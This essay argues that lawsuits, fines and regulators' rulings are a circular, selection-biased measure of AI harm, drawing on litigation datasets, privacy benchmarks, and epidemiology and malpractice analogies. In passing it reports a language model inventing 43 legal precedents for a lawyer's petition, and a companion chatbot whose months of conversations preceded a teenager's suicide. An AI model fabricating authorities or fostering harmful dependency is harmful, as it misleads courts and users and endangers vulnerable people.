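# The circularity of measuring AI harm by fines, lawsuits and regulators' decisions

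## Fines, lawsuits and rulings as a measure of AI harm

People often measure the harm artificial intelligence does by counting lawsuits over AI, adding up regulators' fines, or sorting court rulings by subject. Subjects with more cases then look like more serious problems. Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni (2025), in *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation*, did this with 347 US court cases and concluded that cybersecurity is the dominant AI challenge, well ahead of algorithmic bias. Insurers also use legal records to judge what AI might cost them, and computer scientists use them to grade AI models.

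The record of fines, lawsuits and rulings is a doubtful measure of AI harm, because it depends on more than how much harm occurs. A case exists only if some law allows it and somebody has the means and the will to bring it. Regulators may look at old cases when they decide where to search for new ones, and companies look at them when they decide what to change. So the number of cases depends partly on earlier cases. Anyone who uses that number as the standard for measuring harm, or for judging whether regulation works, risks checking the legal system against its own results.

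### Terms

An *enforcement outcome* is the recorded result of legal action: a fine, settlement, judgment, order, recall or decision to close a case. It is not always a punishment. In 2021, New York's financial regulator investigated claims that the Apple Card discriminated and found no violations. *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025), a white paper from the AI insurer Armilla, cites the case as evidence that good documentation limits liability. Many counts of AI cases include pending lawsuits, which have no outcome yet.

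*Harm* means a setback to the interests of people or society. A *violation* is conduct that breaks a legal rule, and either can occur without the other.

A setback and a violation can each occur without the other. *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) describes Haghshenas v. Canada, a 2023 case in which an applicant challenged a visa refusal. Chinook, a software tool that speeds up Canadian immigration processing, had influenced the decision, though it is hard to say how much. The court upheld the process because a human officer had the final say. The applicant still had no visa, so there was a setback but no violation. Global Predictions, an investment adviser, is an example of the opposite. US regulators took action against the firm in March 2024 over specific misstatements about what its AI could do. As Armilla points out, they did not rest the case on general assertions of consumer harm.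 Some client may have lost money by believing the firm, but nobody had to show that.

A *proxy* is something people measure in place of what they want to know. Raghupathi and colleagues, in their review of earlier research, recount a well-known failure of a proxy in health care. A widely used algorithm estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. Black patients have historically received less care at the same level of illness, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Just as cost reflected access to care as well as illness, a count of lawsuits may reflect access to lawyers as well as harm.

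*Ground truth* is the set of values that people treat as correct when they check a measure, a model or a policy. It differs from a proxy in how people respond when another source disagrees with it. If another source lists many more cases of algorithmic bias than the courts do, someone who uses court cases as a proxy will wonder whether the courts are missing something, while someone who uses them as ground truth will conclude that the other source is wrong.

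### The Fordham study

Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni, of Fordham University's business school, provide a clear and careful example of the practice. They searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, for state and federal cases that mention terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "algorithm". The search returned 661 documents. They dropped 62 that had little to do with AI and another 252 that duplicated a dispute already in the set, which left 347 cases. They sorted these by hand into nine issue areas.

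| Issue area | Cases | Share of the 347 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and data breaches | 116 | 33.4% |
| Intellectual property and AI ownership | 61 | 17.6% |
| Misrepresentation and inflated claims about AI | 59 | 17.0% |
| Criminal justice and due process | 37 | 10.7% |
| Employment automation | 33 | 9.5% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 31 | 8.9% |
| Platform accountability | 21 | 6.1% |
| Algorithmic bias | 19 | 5.5% |
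| Government use of AI | 6 | 1.7% |

Some cases fell into more than one area, so the 347 cases have 383 tags and the shares add up to about 110%. As a check, two researchers independently coded 50 of the cases. Their agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Raghupathi and colleagues infer from these shares a mismatch between writing on AI ethics, which dwells on fairness and transparency, and court cases, which mostly concern data security and intellectual property. They suggest that policymakers use evidence from litigation to focus oversight on problems that have already had real-world consequences.

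The ranking is less solid than the table makes it look, because it changes with the method used to group the cases. The same study also ran two topic models on the 347 cases. These algorithms group documents by shared vocabulary, without preset categories. Data breaches, the largest area in the hand count, do not form a topic in either model. Raghupathi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the breach cases, which include class actions, individual complaints and regulatory proceedings. That may be so, but the largest topic in one of the models, with 76 cases, concerns requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the nearest area in the hand count has six cases.

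Other collections produce different rankings. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) classified federal court opinions and found that intellectual property was the largest category, at 28.79%, with data protection at 9.17%. Assunção's database, AI on Trial, holds 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions, and its largest group (92 cases) concerns the legal profession. In one of them, a Brazilian lawyer filed a petition containing 43 precedents that a language model had made up.

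Much of the disagreement probably comes from different rules about which cases to include. *DAIL*, a litigation database from George Washington University's Ethical Tech Initiative, includes cases once a complaint is filed, whether or not a court ever publishes a decision. It covers disputes over whether an AI system can be an author or an inventor, but leaves out suits over patents on AI technology. Yu and Hutson count such patent suits under intellectual property, their largest category. Neither choice is wrong, but the largest category in a dataset partly reflects what its compilers chose to include, not just which harm is greatest.

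### Insurers and lawyers

Insurers normally set prices from a loss history, the record of what past claims have cost. For AI that history is thin, and litigation data help fill the gap. Armilla keeps a database of 189 US lawsuits and enforcement actions since 2012, coded by type of system, industry, legal theory and outcome, and combines it with technical tests of its clients' systems. It adds the tests because it regards past claims as inherently backward-looking, since courts judge models that companies deployed years earlier. Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global that Testudo, a start-up backed by Lloyd's of London, has software that scans US litigation data to find where liability comes from.

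Intelligent Insurer's *US GenAI lawsuits surge nearly 1000% from 2012 to 2025* (2026) reports a count by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in which lawsuits over generative AI rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. This rise alone does not establish that the technology became more harmful, because use of generative AI was also growing. Establishing that would require a measure of *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred.

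Much of this matters little to a liability insurer, which pays when somebody makes a claim against its client, so lawsuits are nearly what it wants to measure. Much of it also matters little to lawyers, because rulings do reveal legal risk. Kiesow Cortez and Maslej (2023), in *Adjudication of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making Cases*, examined six European and US cases to map the legal risks of deploying AI. But a history of liability can be misread as a history of harm. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers, the companies that use AI in their business, barely appear so far. That may be because deployers do little harm, or because the people they harm seldom learn that an AI system was involved.

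### Rulings as correct answers

Machine-learning researchers go beyond counting rulings and use them to test whether a model can recognise unlawful conduct. Such a test needs examples with the correct answer attached (a label), and rulings are a readily available source.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a test for privacy law, *PrivaCI-Bench*. For the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, they gathered 2,462 cases from online databases and enforcement trackers and labelled them all "prohibited". They took the 675 "permitted" examples from companies' privacy policies, reasoning that large technology companies write these carefully to meet the law and that earlier studies had matched the policies to particular rules. They value court cases for their "clean labels with professional judgments".

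Each example has exactly one label, but the "prohibited" label comes from an authority's ruling and the "permitted" label from a company's description of its own conduct. A practice that broke the GDPR without attracting a ruling could therefore enter this part of the test only as an example of lawful behaviour. The imbalance between the two labels also inflates the models' scores. A model that answered "prohibited" every time would score 78% on the GDPR cases, compared with 92% for the best model that Li and colleagues tried.

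*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of that test and adds 406 decisions of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, with labels taken directly from the Commission's findings. In one case, an agency passed 170 million facial images to 24 outside companies in June 2020 and published the details only in October 2021. The label shows that the agency violated its duty to disclose, but not whether the transfer harmed the people in the images.

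Their system also treats facts that the case file leaves open as no violation. Kim and colleagues justify this with the Latin legal maxim that what is not in the file is not in the world. The rule makes sense for predicting a ruling, since the burden of proof lies with the accuser. But a measure of harm that used this rule would count every gap in the evidence as an absence of harm.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) is a test set for guardrails, the filters that screen what users ask of an AI model. It takes the GDPR cases in PrivaCI-Bench that involved violations and uses a model to write "unsafe" user requests based on each one. An authority's finding against one company thus becomes part of the standard for what a chatbot should refuse.

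### The case for legal records

These researchers had reason to choose legal records, because the alternatives all have serious faults, which Raghupathi and colleagues review. Ethics guidelines state what ought to happen and surveys measure what people fear, so neither records actual harm. Audits, in which researchers test a system directly, find real faults but are expensive and cover one system at a time. *Incident databases*, which are public catalogues of reported AI harms, draw mostly on the news and so favour spectacular failures at famous companies over routine ones. The bar for entry is also low. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the best-known catalogue, the AI Incident Database, requires only an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated.

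If a court has heard both sides and found that an AI system injured somebody, that finding is better evidence of harm than a newspaper story or a survey answer. The two sides have opposed interests, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Lawyers have to state a claim precisely if they want to win it, and courts set out the facts in detail and keep the records. Suing takes money and effort, which discourages people whose worry is only hypothetical. Judges also do not write their rulings to support a researcher's theory about AI.

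The builders of test sets also have a practical argument for using real cases, which are richer than invented ones. When Li and colleagues made their test, there were no rulings yet under the EU's AI Act, so they had a model write stories around the questions in an online compliance checker. The stories were unconvincing as accounts of things that might really happen, and the models had trouble working out who was who.

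This is a strong case for using legal records as evidence, but it describes the actual collections less well, because much of their material never went through the filter. Some databases count a complaint from the day it is filed, when it is only one side's allegation. The 347 Fordham cases include a topic for frivolous AI claims that ended in sanctions. They also include requests for government documents and the dispute over whether an AI system can be named as an inventor on a patent, where it is hard to identify anyone injured by AI.

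### Selection bias and circularity

Two objections to legal records are easy to confuse. The more familiar one is *selection bias*, which arises when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Raghupathi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases leave out disputes the parties resolved informally and may underrepresent confidential settlements and arbitration, and they advise readers to treat the results as conservative estimates.

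That advice guards against misreading the totals but not the ranking, on which the study's recommendations are based. The number of cases in an area equals the number of harms multiplied by the share of them that reach court. The study has 116 data-breach cases and 19 bias cases, a ratio of about six to one. If victims of a data breach are six times as likely to end up in court as victims of a biased algorithm, then the two harms are about equally common, and the whole gap between 33.4% and 5.5% comes from who sues. This is plausible because companies often have to notify people of a breach, while a rejected job applicant seldom finds out how the employer's software ranked the applications. The true multiple cannot be worked out from the 347 cases.

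Still, selection bias has a remedy in principle. With an outside estimate of the share that reaches court, one can correct the count.

*Circularity* is a different fault, in which the standard depends on the thing it is meant to check. If a legislator asks whether regulators pursue the most serious AI harms, but judges how serious a harm is by how heavily it was sanctioned, the answer will be yes whatever the regulators do. Even a complete list of sanctions would give the same answer. The dependence can arise in three ways.

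The circularity can arise by definition, when people count as harm only what somebody has sanctioned or taken to court. Raghupathi and colleagues come close to this when they contrast the "actual" problems found in litigation with "speculative" ones, because a harm that no law covers then counts as speculative. Yu and Hutson found large gaps between federal court opinions and catalogued incidents, and conclude that outcomes in court depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes cover. The circularity is easiest to see in the test sets, where a model that flags a damaging practice gets no credit for it, and may lose points, if no authority has ruled on that practice.

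Regulators' searches create circularity over time through a feedback loop. Past sanctions determine where regulators look, and what they find there leads to the next sanctions. Suppose a regulator follows the Fordham advice and moves staff from algorithmic bias to data security. The next count will probably contain more data-security cases and fewer bias cases, even if neither harm has changed, and the advice will look better as a result.

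Companies make the measure circular by responding to it. They change whatever attracts sanctions, so sanctions fall and the record improves, whether or not the people at risk are safer. Insurers encourage these changes. Testudo tries to lower the liability risks that its scans find, which Ross compares to home insurers' advice on protecting a house from wildfire. Armilla recommends testing AI systems continuously and documenting the tests as a shield against liability. Testing may well catch faults before they hurt someone, but the documentation helps in court even if the system has not changed. Lawsuits could fall in either case, so a drop in their number does not show whether the system became safer.

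## How harms drop out between occurrence and sanction

A harm appears in a count of sanctions only if it meets seven conditions. Someone must notice it, trace it to an AI system and report it. A law must cover it. A regulator or claimant must pursue the case, an authority must decide it against the firm, and someone must publish the result.

### The pass-rate model

The *pass rate* of a step is the share of harms that get through it, out of those that got through every earlier step. For any type of harm, the number of recorded cases is then

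recorded cases = true harms × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

where p₁ to p₇ are the seven pass rates for that type of harm.

Because the rates multiply, modest differences between them grow into large ones. Suppose 80% of one type of harm and 60% of another get through each of the seven steps. About 21% of the first type then reach the record, compared with 2.8% of the second, so a harm of the first type is about seven and a half times as likely to be recorded.

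The effect can reverse a ranking. The invented example below merges some of the seven steps to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Someone notices the harm | 10% | 2% |
| Someone traces it to an AI system and reports it | 50% | 5% |
| A law covers it and somebody pursues it | 40% | 10% |
| An authority decides against the firm and the result becomes public | 50% | 50% |
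| Recorded cases | 10 | 5 |

Type B is a hundred times as common as type A, but anyone who goes by the record will think type A is the bigger problem. Type B could be wrongful loan refusals, which applicants seldom recognise as wrongful. The overall pass rate is 1% for type A and 0.005% for type B, a 200-fold difference, though no single row accounts for more than a factor of ten.

Nobody has measured all these rates for AI, but epidemiologists have long made similar calculations for food poisoning. A case enters the US statistics only if the ill person sees a doctor and gives a specimen, a laboratory tests for the right germ and finds it, and the result reaches the health authorities. Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimated how many cases go uncounted. Laboratories confirmed about 808 infections a year with *Listeria* and only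 287 with *Vibrio parahaemolyticus*, a bacterium that usually causes milder illness. Their corrected estimates were about 1,600 foodborne illnesses a year from *Listeria* and about 35,000 from *V. parahaemolyticus*.

The reversal comes mostly from differences in who goes to the doctor. In surveys, about 18% of people with ordinary diarrhoea had sought care, and about 19% of those had given a stool sample. For *Listeria*, which hospitalises most people confirmed to have it, Scallan and colleagues assumed that 90% seek care and 80% of those give a specimen. The *Listeria* percentages are assumptions, but the uncertainty ranges of the two final estimates are far apart.

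The raw count did rank the deadlier disease first, though. *Listeria* killed an estimated 255 people a year and *V. parahaemolyticus* about four. Severe illnesses are more likely to be counted, so the count is a better guide to deaths than to illnesses. Lawsuits may likewise be a better guide to deaths caused by AI than to its milder harms, because a death is more likely than an inconvenience to lead to a lawsuit.

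### When rankings and trends survive

An incomplete record can still rank types of harm correctly. If the same share of each type reaches the record, the order stays the same. It also stays the same when the shares differ, as long as they differ by a smaller factor than the recorded totals do.

Sometimes a group of cases is confirmed at nearly equal rates. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) updated earlier estimates for seven major pathogens. For those with surveillance data, the estimated number of illnesses per confirmed illness ranged from 1.7 for *Listeria* to 52.8 for *Campylobacter*. Among patients ill enough to go to hospital, the range was only 1.5 to 1.7. Ranking the pathogens by confirmed hospital cases should therefore be roughly right, although the rates agree partly because the paper used the *Salmonella* figure for two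 other pathogens. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare only harms that almost always come to light, such as deaths in self-driving car crashes.

For trends to be reliable, the pass rate for each type of harm has to stay the same over time, though it may differ between types. If the record includes 1% of cases of some harm in both 2024 and 2025, and recorded cases double, the harm has doubled too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* relies on this when it compares periods instead of estimating totals, since a stable bias cancels out if the measurement method is fixed.

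Pass rates often change, however. Between the two sets of food-poisoning estimates, confirmed infections with one group of toxin-producing *E. coli* strains rose about tenfold, from about 1,600 to about 15,600 a year. Laboratories had meanwhile adopted more sensitive tests, and the estimated number of illnesses for each confirmed one fell from 107 to 43. The estimated total number of infections therefore rose only about fourfold, and that figure is rough because the estimation methods also changed.

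The pass rates for AI harms are probably less stable than this, because new laws come into force, journalists learn what to look for, and lawyers copy claims that have worked. All three could have contributed to the 137% rise in lawsuits over generative AI between 2024 and 2025.

Researchers can rarely check whether the pass rates are equal or stable, because calculating a pass rate requires the number of harms that occurred, which is what people hope to learn from the record. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by asking a sample of the public about recent illness, whether or not they saw a doctor. But Hilbert (2026) observes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every report is "a floor rather than a measurement".

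### Missed harms and false entries

In the model so far, every recorded case is a real harm. In practice some are not, so we need two numbers to describe how good a record is. *Sensitivity* is the share of real harms that the record includes. *Positive predictive value* is the share of recorded cases in which real harm occurred. Public-health agencies use both. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assesses outbreak-detection systems partly by the balance between them, because a system that misses few outbreaks may also raise many false alarms that someone has to investigate.

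With false entries included, the equation becomes

recorded cases = true harms × sensitivity ÷ positive predictive value

A type of harm can have many recorded cases because it is common, because a large share of cases are recorded, or because many of the entries are mistaken.

Medical malpractice is one of the few fields where researchers have measured both the sensitivity and the positive predictive value of a legal record. For *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000), nurses and doctors reviewed 14,700 hospital records from 1992 and found 161 injuries caused by negligence. The researchers then matched the patients to malpractice insurers' files and found that 18 had made claims. Only four of those claims came from the 161 negligently injured patients, so the claims had a sensitivity of 2.5% and a positive predictive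 value of 22%. In ten of the 18 claims, the reviewers found no injury from medical care.

These figures rest on only eighteen claims, and the reviewers worked from written records, which may omit things that a patient or lawyer knew. A claim is also only a demand for money, so later stages can weed out weak ones, though they do so imperfectly. According to *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, a study of payments for surgical errors that should never happen, many claims involving errors close without payment, while some claims without an identified error lead to payment.

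The table sets the malpractice figures beside two invented records of a world with 100,000 real AI harms.

| Record | Entries | Entries with real harm | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments (invented) | 100 | 95 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Automatic alerts for any complaint that mentions AI (invented) | 9,000,000 | 90,000 | 1% | 90% |
| Malpractice claims, with negligent injury as the harm (Studdert and colleagues) | 18 | 4 | 22% | 2.5% |

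The judgments are good evidence that a certain kind of harm exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. The usual defence of legal records is that courts hear both sides and examine the facts, which supports the records' positive predictive value but not their sensitivity. Hilbert's "floor" holds only if false entries do not outnumber the real harms that the record misses. The invented alerts would put the number of harms at 90 times its true value.

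Malpractice research also shows that comparing totals can overstate the share of victims who make claims. Only about one in 40 victims of negligence across the two states made a claim, even though Colorado had one claim for every 6.7 negligent injuries. Most claims came from people whom the reviewers did not consider victims of negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) had found the same pattern in New York, with 7.6 negligent injuries per claim but claims from only eight of the 280 negligently injured patients in their sample. Dividing the number of AI lawsuits by an estimate of AI harms could similarly overstate the share of harms that lead to lawsuits, unless someone matched each lawsuit to a harm.

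Negligently injured patients who did not make claims were older, more likely to rely on public insurance, and more likely to have only a minor disability from the injury than Colorado patients who did. So the likelihood that a harm leads to a claim can differ between people who suffer the same kind of harm, as well as between kinds of harm.

Making claims easier to win does not remove the problem. Norway compensates injured patients through a central no-fault system, which avoids scattering claims across the courts. But *Beyond complication rates*, a study of neurosurgery claims there, cautions that the claims do not directly measure how often complications occur. They show which events patients submit and which of those reviewers judge compensable.

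### From incident to sanction

For AI, the closest thing to a published version of the pass-rate model concerns incident databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a funnel with six stages:

- The harm occurs and is detectable.
- Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
- Somebody creates a record of it, and the record survives.
- The record reaches a person who reports it.
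- The database picks up the report.
- The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The biases at these stages, according to the framework, "compound multiplicatively".

Enforcement has the same early stages as the incident funnel, followed by four of its own: a law has to cover the harm, somebody has to pursue it, an authority has to decide against the firm, and the outcome has to become public. Compiling a database of legal cases then repeats the last two stages of the incident funnel, because the researcher has to find each case and classify it as being about AI.

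The early stages differ, however, because a regulator can demand documents that a journalist cannot get, and may uncover harms that never reach the news. Regulators also keep some of what they learn private. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems, but the authorities that receive the reports have no mandate to share them with the public.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how many harms get through the later stages. It examines what followed 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Investigations followed 357 incidents (34%), though journalists or the companies themselves carried out some of these. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220. Legal action followed 176 incidents (17%), punitive consequences such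 as fines, bans and criminal charges followed 114 (11%), and victims received compensation in 65 (6%).

Even among harms that somebody had noticed, blamed on AI or automation, and publicised, only about one in nine led to a sanction. The share among all AI harms is probably much lower, because most unpublicised harms have little chance of reaching a regulator or a court. More of the publicised incidents may eventually lead to a sanction, because few of the lawsuits had finished when data collection ended in December 2024.

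The percentages are also approximate, because Xiao and colleagues classified the responses with a language model that agreed with human coders on 87% of a test sample. The rarest outcomes are the least certain, because a few false positives could make up a large part of a 6% total.

The chance of a sanction also depends on who takes legal action. Users who were harmed did so in 84 incidents, and harmed people who had not used the system did so in 27. Regulators did so in only 23, but Xiao and colleagues found that their actions were far more likely to have concrete consequences. A harm that only its victims pursue is therefore less likely to end in a sanction than an equally serious one that a regulator pursues.

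### Sudden events and slow harms

The steps filter out some kinds of harm more than others. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, mostly from a monitor run by the OECD. A third (447) involved the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of a child, often through fabricated images. Addiction or compulsive use was the main harm to the child in 79.

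Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation is therefore the more common harm. Public reporting is more likely to cover events that are sudden, alarming and easy to take to court. Emotional dependency and subtle persuasion build up in private and seldom produce a specific event to report. The collection also lacks the children's own accounts, since every incident reached it through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company.

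The coding rules can make slow harms even harder to see, because each incident receives only one code for the harm to the individual child. One case in the collection concerns a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm as loss of life and recorded the attachment that preceded it under a separate heading, for how the system failed. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves the attachment out of a count of harms. The case would probably not have been recorded at all if the boy had not died.

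The study cannot show how large the gap is, because its data also omit the missing harms. The undercount is inferred from how incidents become public. The malpractice findings make it more plausible, because less severe injuries tended not to lead to claims there too.

### Harms that leave almost no record

Some kinds of harm have such low pass rates that their absence from enforcement records means almost nothing.

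If a pricing algorithm overcharges a million people by $20 each, the total loss is $20 million, but nobody will pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $20. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI legal services, argues that the cost of establishing liability in individual cases leads to systematic under-enforcement. A class action can help by joining many small claims into one. The delivery company DoorDash paid $2.5 million to settle a class action over misleading tipping practices.

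A class action requires somebody to notice the pattern, which can be hard when many people each lose a little. Hilbert cites an estimate that Black and Latinx borrowers paid $765 million a year in extra interest because of discrimination. A borrower who sees only one offer cannot know what someone else would have paid. The incident-monitoring framework describes a similar harm that is unlikely to enter any database. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes, no victim can afford to pursue it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

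Harms can also drop out because they surface late. If a harm takes five years to surface, the company may by then have replaced the model and deleted the logs, and the deadline for suing may have passed. Even without these obstacles, today's cases reflect use from five years ago, which was one thirty-second of today's if use has doubled every year. Records of a young, fast-growing technology therefore consist mostly of harms that show up quickly.

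New kinds of harm are hard to recognise and expensive to prove. When a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, the hospital's own record often makes the fault obvious. According to the study of surgical payments, such cases may be over-represented among paid claims for this reason. An AI case may lack such clear evidence. Hilbert notes that it is hard to prove fault inside an opaque model, and to divide responsibility when many companies contributed to one system.

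Later victims would have an easier case if an earlier court had already answered these questions, but that rarely happens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the vast majority of US injury cases end in dismissal or settlement. Almost none produce findings of fact or a precedent.

Catastrophes are missing for a simpler reason. A disaster that has not yet happened cannot have led to a sanction. A disaster with a 2% chance of occurring each year would have an 82% chance of not occurring in ten years. If it did not occur, even a perfect enforcement record would omit it, though its expected harm could be larger than that of everything on the record.

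People would notice a catastrophe, but a count of cases might include it as a single entry, and the money recovered would not reflect its size either. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists two limits on what lawsuits can achieve: the people responsible may be unable to pay, and they may never be sued. The two are connected, since a claimant has little reason to sue a firm that has no money.

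*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that, for firms with considerable assets, insolvency only really matters in large catastrophes. A firm worth $1 billion that caused $50 billion of damage could pay for at most 2% of it. Small firms reach the limit of what they can pay much sooner. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* considers the problem especially serious for AI legal services, which often come from young companies with limited funds, so even ordinary mistakes by these companies may never lead to a lawsuit.

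## What the law counts as harm and what it leaves out

A *cognizable harm* is one for which existing law lets somebody bring a claim. The same kind of harm can be cognizable in some cases and not in others. India's Consumer Protection Act, for example, covers emotional distress only when it accompanies an injury, an illness or damage to property. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) lists chatbots that encourage self-harm among the dangers the Act may cover. Under the Act's definition, a user who hurt himself could claim for the injury and the accompanying distress, but a user who suffered the same distress without injury or illness could not claim for it.

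The United States has no general federal law on AI, so claimants have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Some harms fit those laws much better than others.

### Court opinions and incident reports compared

Yu and Hutson provide the most direct evidence on this filter. They compared federal court opinions (judges' written explanations of their decisions) with the AI Incident Database. They searched GovInfo, the US government's online archive, for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and required the term to appear in an opinion's first ten pages. They found 727 opinions and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026.

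The researchers developed seven categories by reading samples of the opinions, then had a language model, GPT-5, sort the rest. They checked 50 of its answers by hand and found agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The incidents, which seem to number 988 judging by the percentages, already had labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a classification of AI risks. One researcher matched those labels to the seven categories.

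The largest group of opinions, 217 of the 559, concerns the use of AI in litigation itself, such as court filings written with a chatbot. The study's main percentages are based on a narrower set of 469 opinions, which still includes some of that group.

| Category of court opinions | Opinions (share of 469) | Nearest category of incidents | Incidents (share of 988) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 (28.79%) | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2 (0.20%) |
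| Discrimination and equity | 22 (4.69%) | Discrimination, misrepresentation and unequal performance across groups | 147 (14.88%) |
| Data protection | 43 (9.17%) | Privacy and security | 76 (7.69%) |
| No clear counterpart | – | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 (26.42%) |
| No clear counterpart | – | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 (8.50%) |

The gap is widest in intellectual property, partly because in 57 of the 135 opinions one owner of an AI system sued another. Overjet and VideaHealth, which both sell AI for dentists, went to court over similar branding. That may well have cost one of them money, but an incident database that records harm to people, property or the environment is unlikely to list it.

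Some incident categories have no legal counterpart partly because incident categories describe what went wrong, while legal categories describe what claim somebody can bring. If an AI system fails and injures a person, the case may appear in court as negligence, which Yu and Hutson file under "harmful conduct". But different labels probably don't explain all the missing counterparts, because the "harmful conduct" category has only 38 opinions and some of them have nothing to do with system failures. In one, the company VoterLabs complained that a consultancy had used its AI service without paying.

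The gap in discrimination is less solid than it looks, because shares depend on what else is in the total. Without the opinions on AI in litigation and on intellectual property, discrimination accounts for 10.6% of the remaining 207 opinions, which is not far below the 14.88% among incidents.

The search terms may also have lowered the discrimination count, since lawyers in such cases often write "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead of "artificial intelligence". For *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) searched for "algorithm" near "discrimination" or "bias". They also searched the web for regulators' actions and for complaints to regulators, and found 15 US actions in all. They warn that their list is incomplete because agencies and state courts keep separate and often closed records.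 Even so, a better search term seems unlikely to have turned up hundreds of cases.

Another researcher might also have matched the categories differently, and the incident database mostly contains incidents that journalists found newsworthy. If journalists favor stories about biased algorithms, 14.88% is too high. The comparison shows that the two records disagree, but not which is more accurate.

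### Cases that end before anyone examines the harm

Before a judge considers whether an AI system hurt somebody, the claimant has to get past several legal barriers, and many cases end at one of them.

To sue in a US federal court, a claimant needs *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. The leading case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2021. The credit agency TransUnion had put alerts on the files of people whose names matched names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez found out about his alert when a car dealership checked his credit and refused to sell to him (Alston & Bird, *Supreme Court Hardens Concrete Injury*, 2021).

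Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose TransUnion files contained a misleading alert. TransUnion had sent reports containing the alert to outside businesses for 1,853 of them, and the Court held that those people had standing. The other 6,332, or 77%, could not pursue the main claim because TransUnion had not sent their alerts to anyone during the period in question.

A record that leaves out alerts nobody read will miss many dangers that later turn into injuries, even if the Court was right that such an alert had not yet hurt anyone. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes how the OECD's AI incident monitor puts these dangers in a separate category, hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Court records have no such category, because a risk of future harm is usually not enough to claim damages.

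The test for concrete injury also favours familiar harms. According to the Federalist Society, a legal association that summarised the case, a claimant must show that their injury closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Someone whose reputation suffers can cite centuries of defamation suits, but someone harmed in a way that only AI makes possible may have nothing comparable to cite.

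Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In Force v. Facebook, the claimants argued that Facebook's algorithm had actively recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, held that Section 230 barred the claims. Yu and Hutson point out that the court never decided whether the algorithm had caused harm, so Facebook's victory is not a finding of no harm.

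The Third Circuit, another appeals court, took a different view in Anderson v. TikTok. Hilbert explains that the court treated an algorithm's selection of videos as the platform's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Whether the law recognizes a harm from a recommendation algorithm can therefore depend on where in the country the lawsuit is filed.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that by October 2025 no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. By then, families had begun to sue chatbot companies over suicides. They included the parents of a 16-year-old in California, who sued OpenAI in August 2025. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several such cases. Settlements may help the families involved, but they don't establish whether Section 230 applies in later cases.

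Courts elsewhere may rule differently. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes a May 2026 preliminary ruling in which a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about certain publishers. The court reasoned that the overviews combine and rewrite existing material into new statements instead of pointing users to it. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's medical advice, for which the United States does not yet have an equivalent of malpractice law.

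Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. *Which Corporate Victims Get Justice?* (Admati and Buchak, 2022), a draft paper on how US law responds to corporate wrongdoing, cites a 2019 count by Szalai. Of the 100 largest US companies, 81 kept customers' claims away from judges and juries, and 78 of those also stopped customers from joining in a class action.

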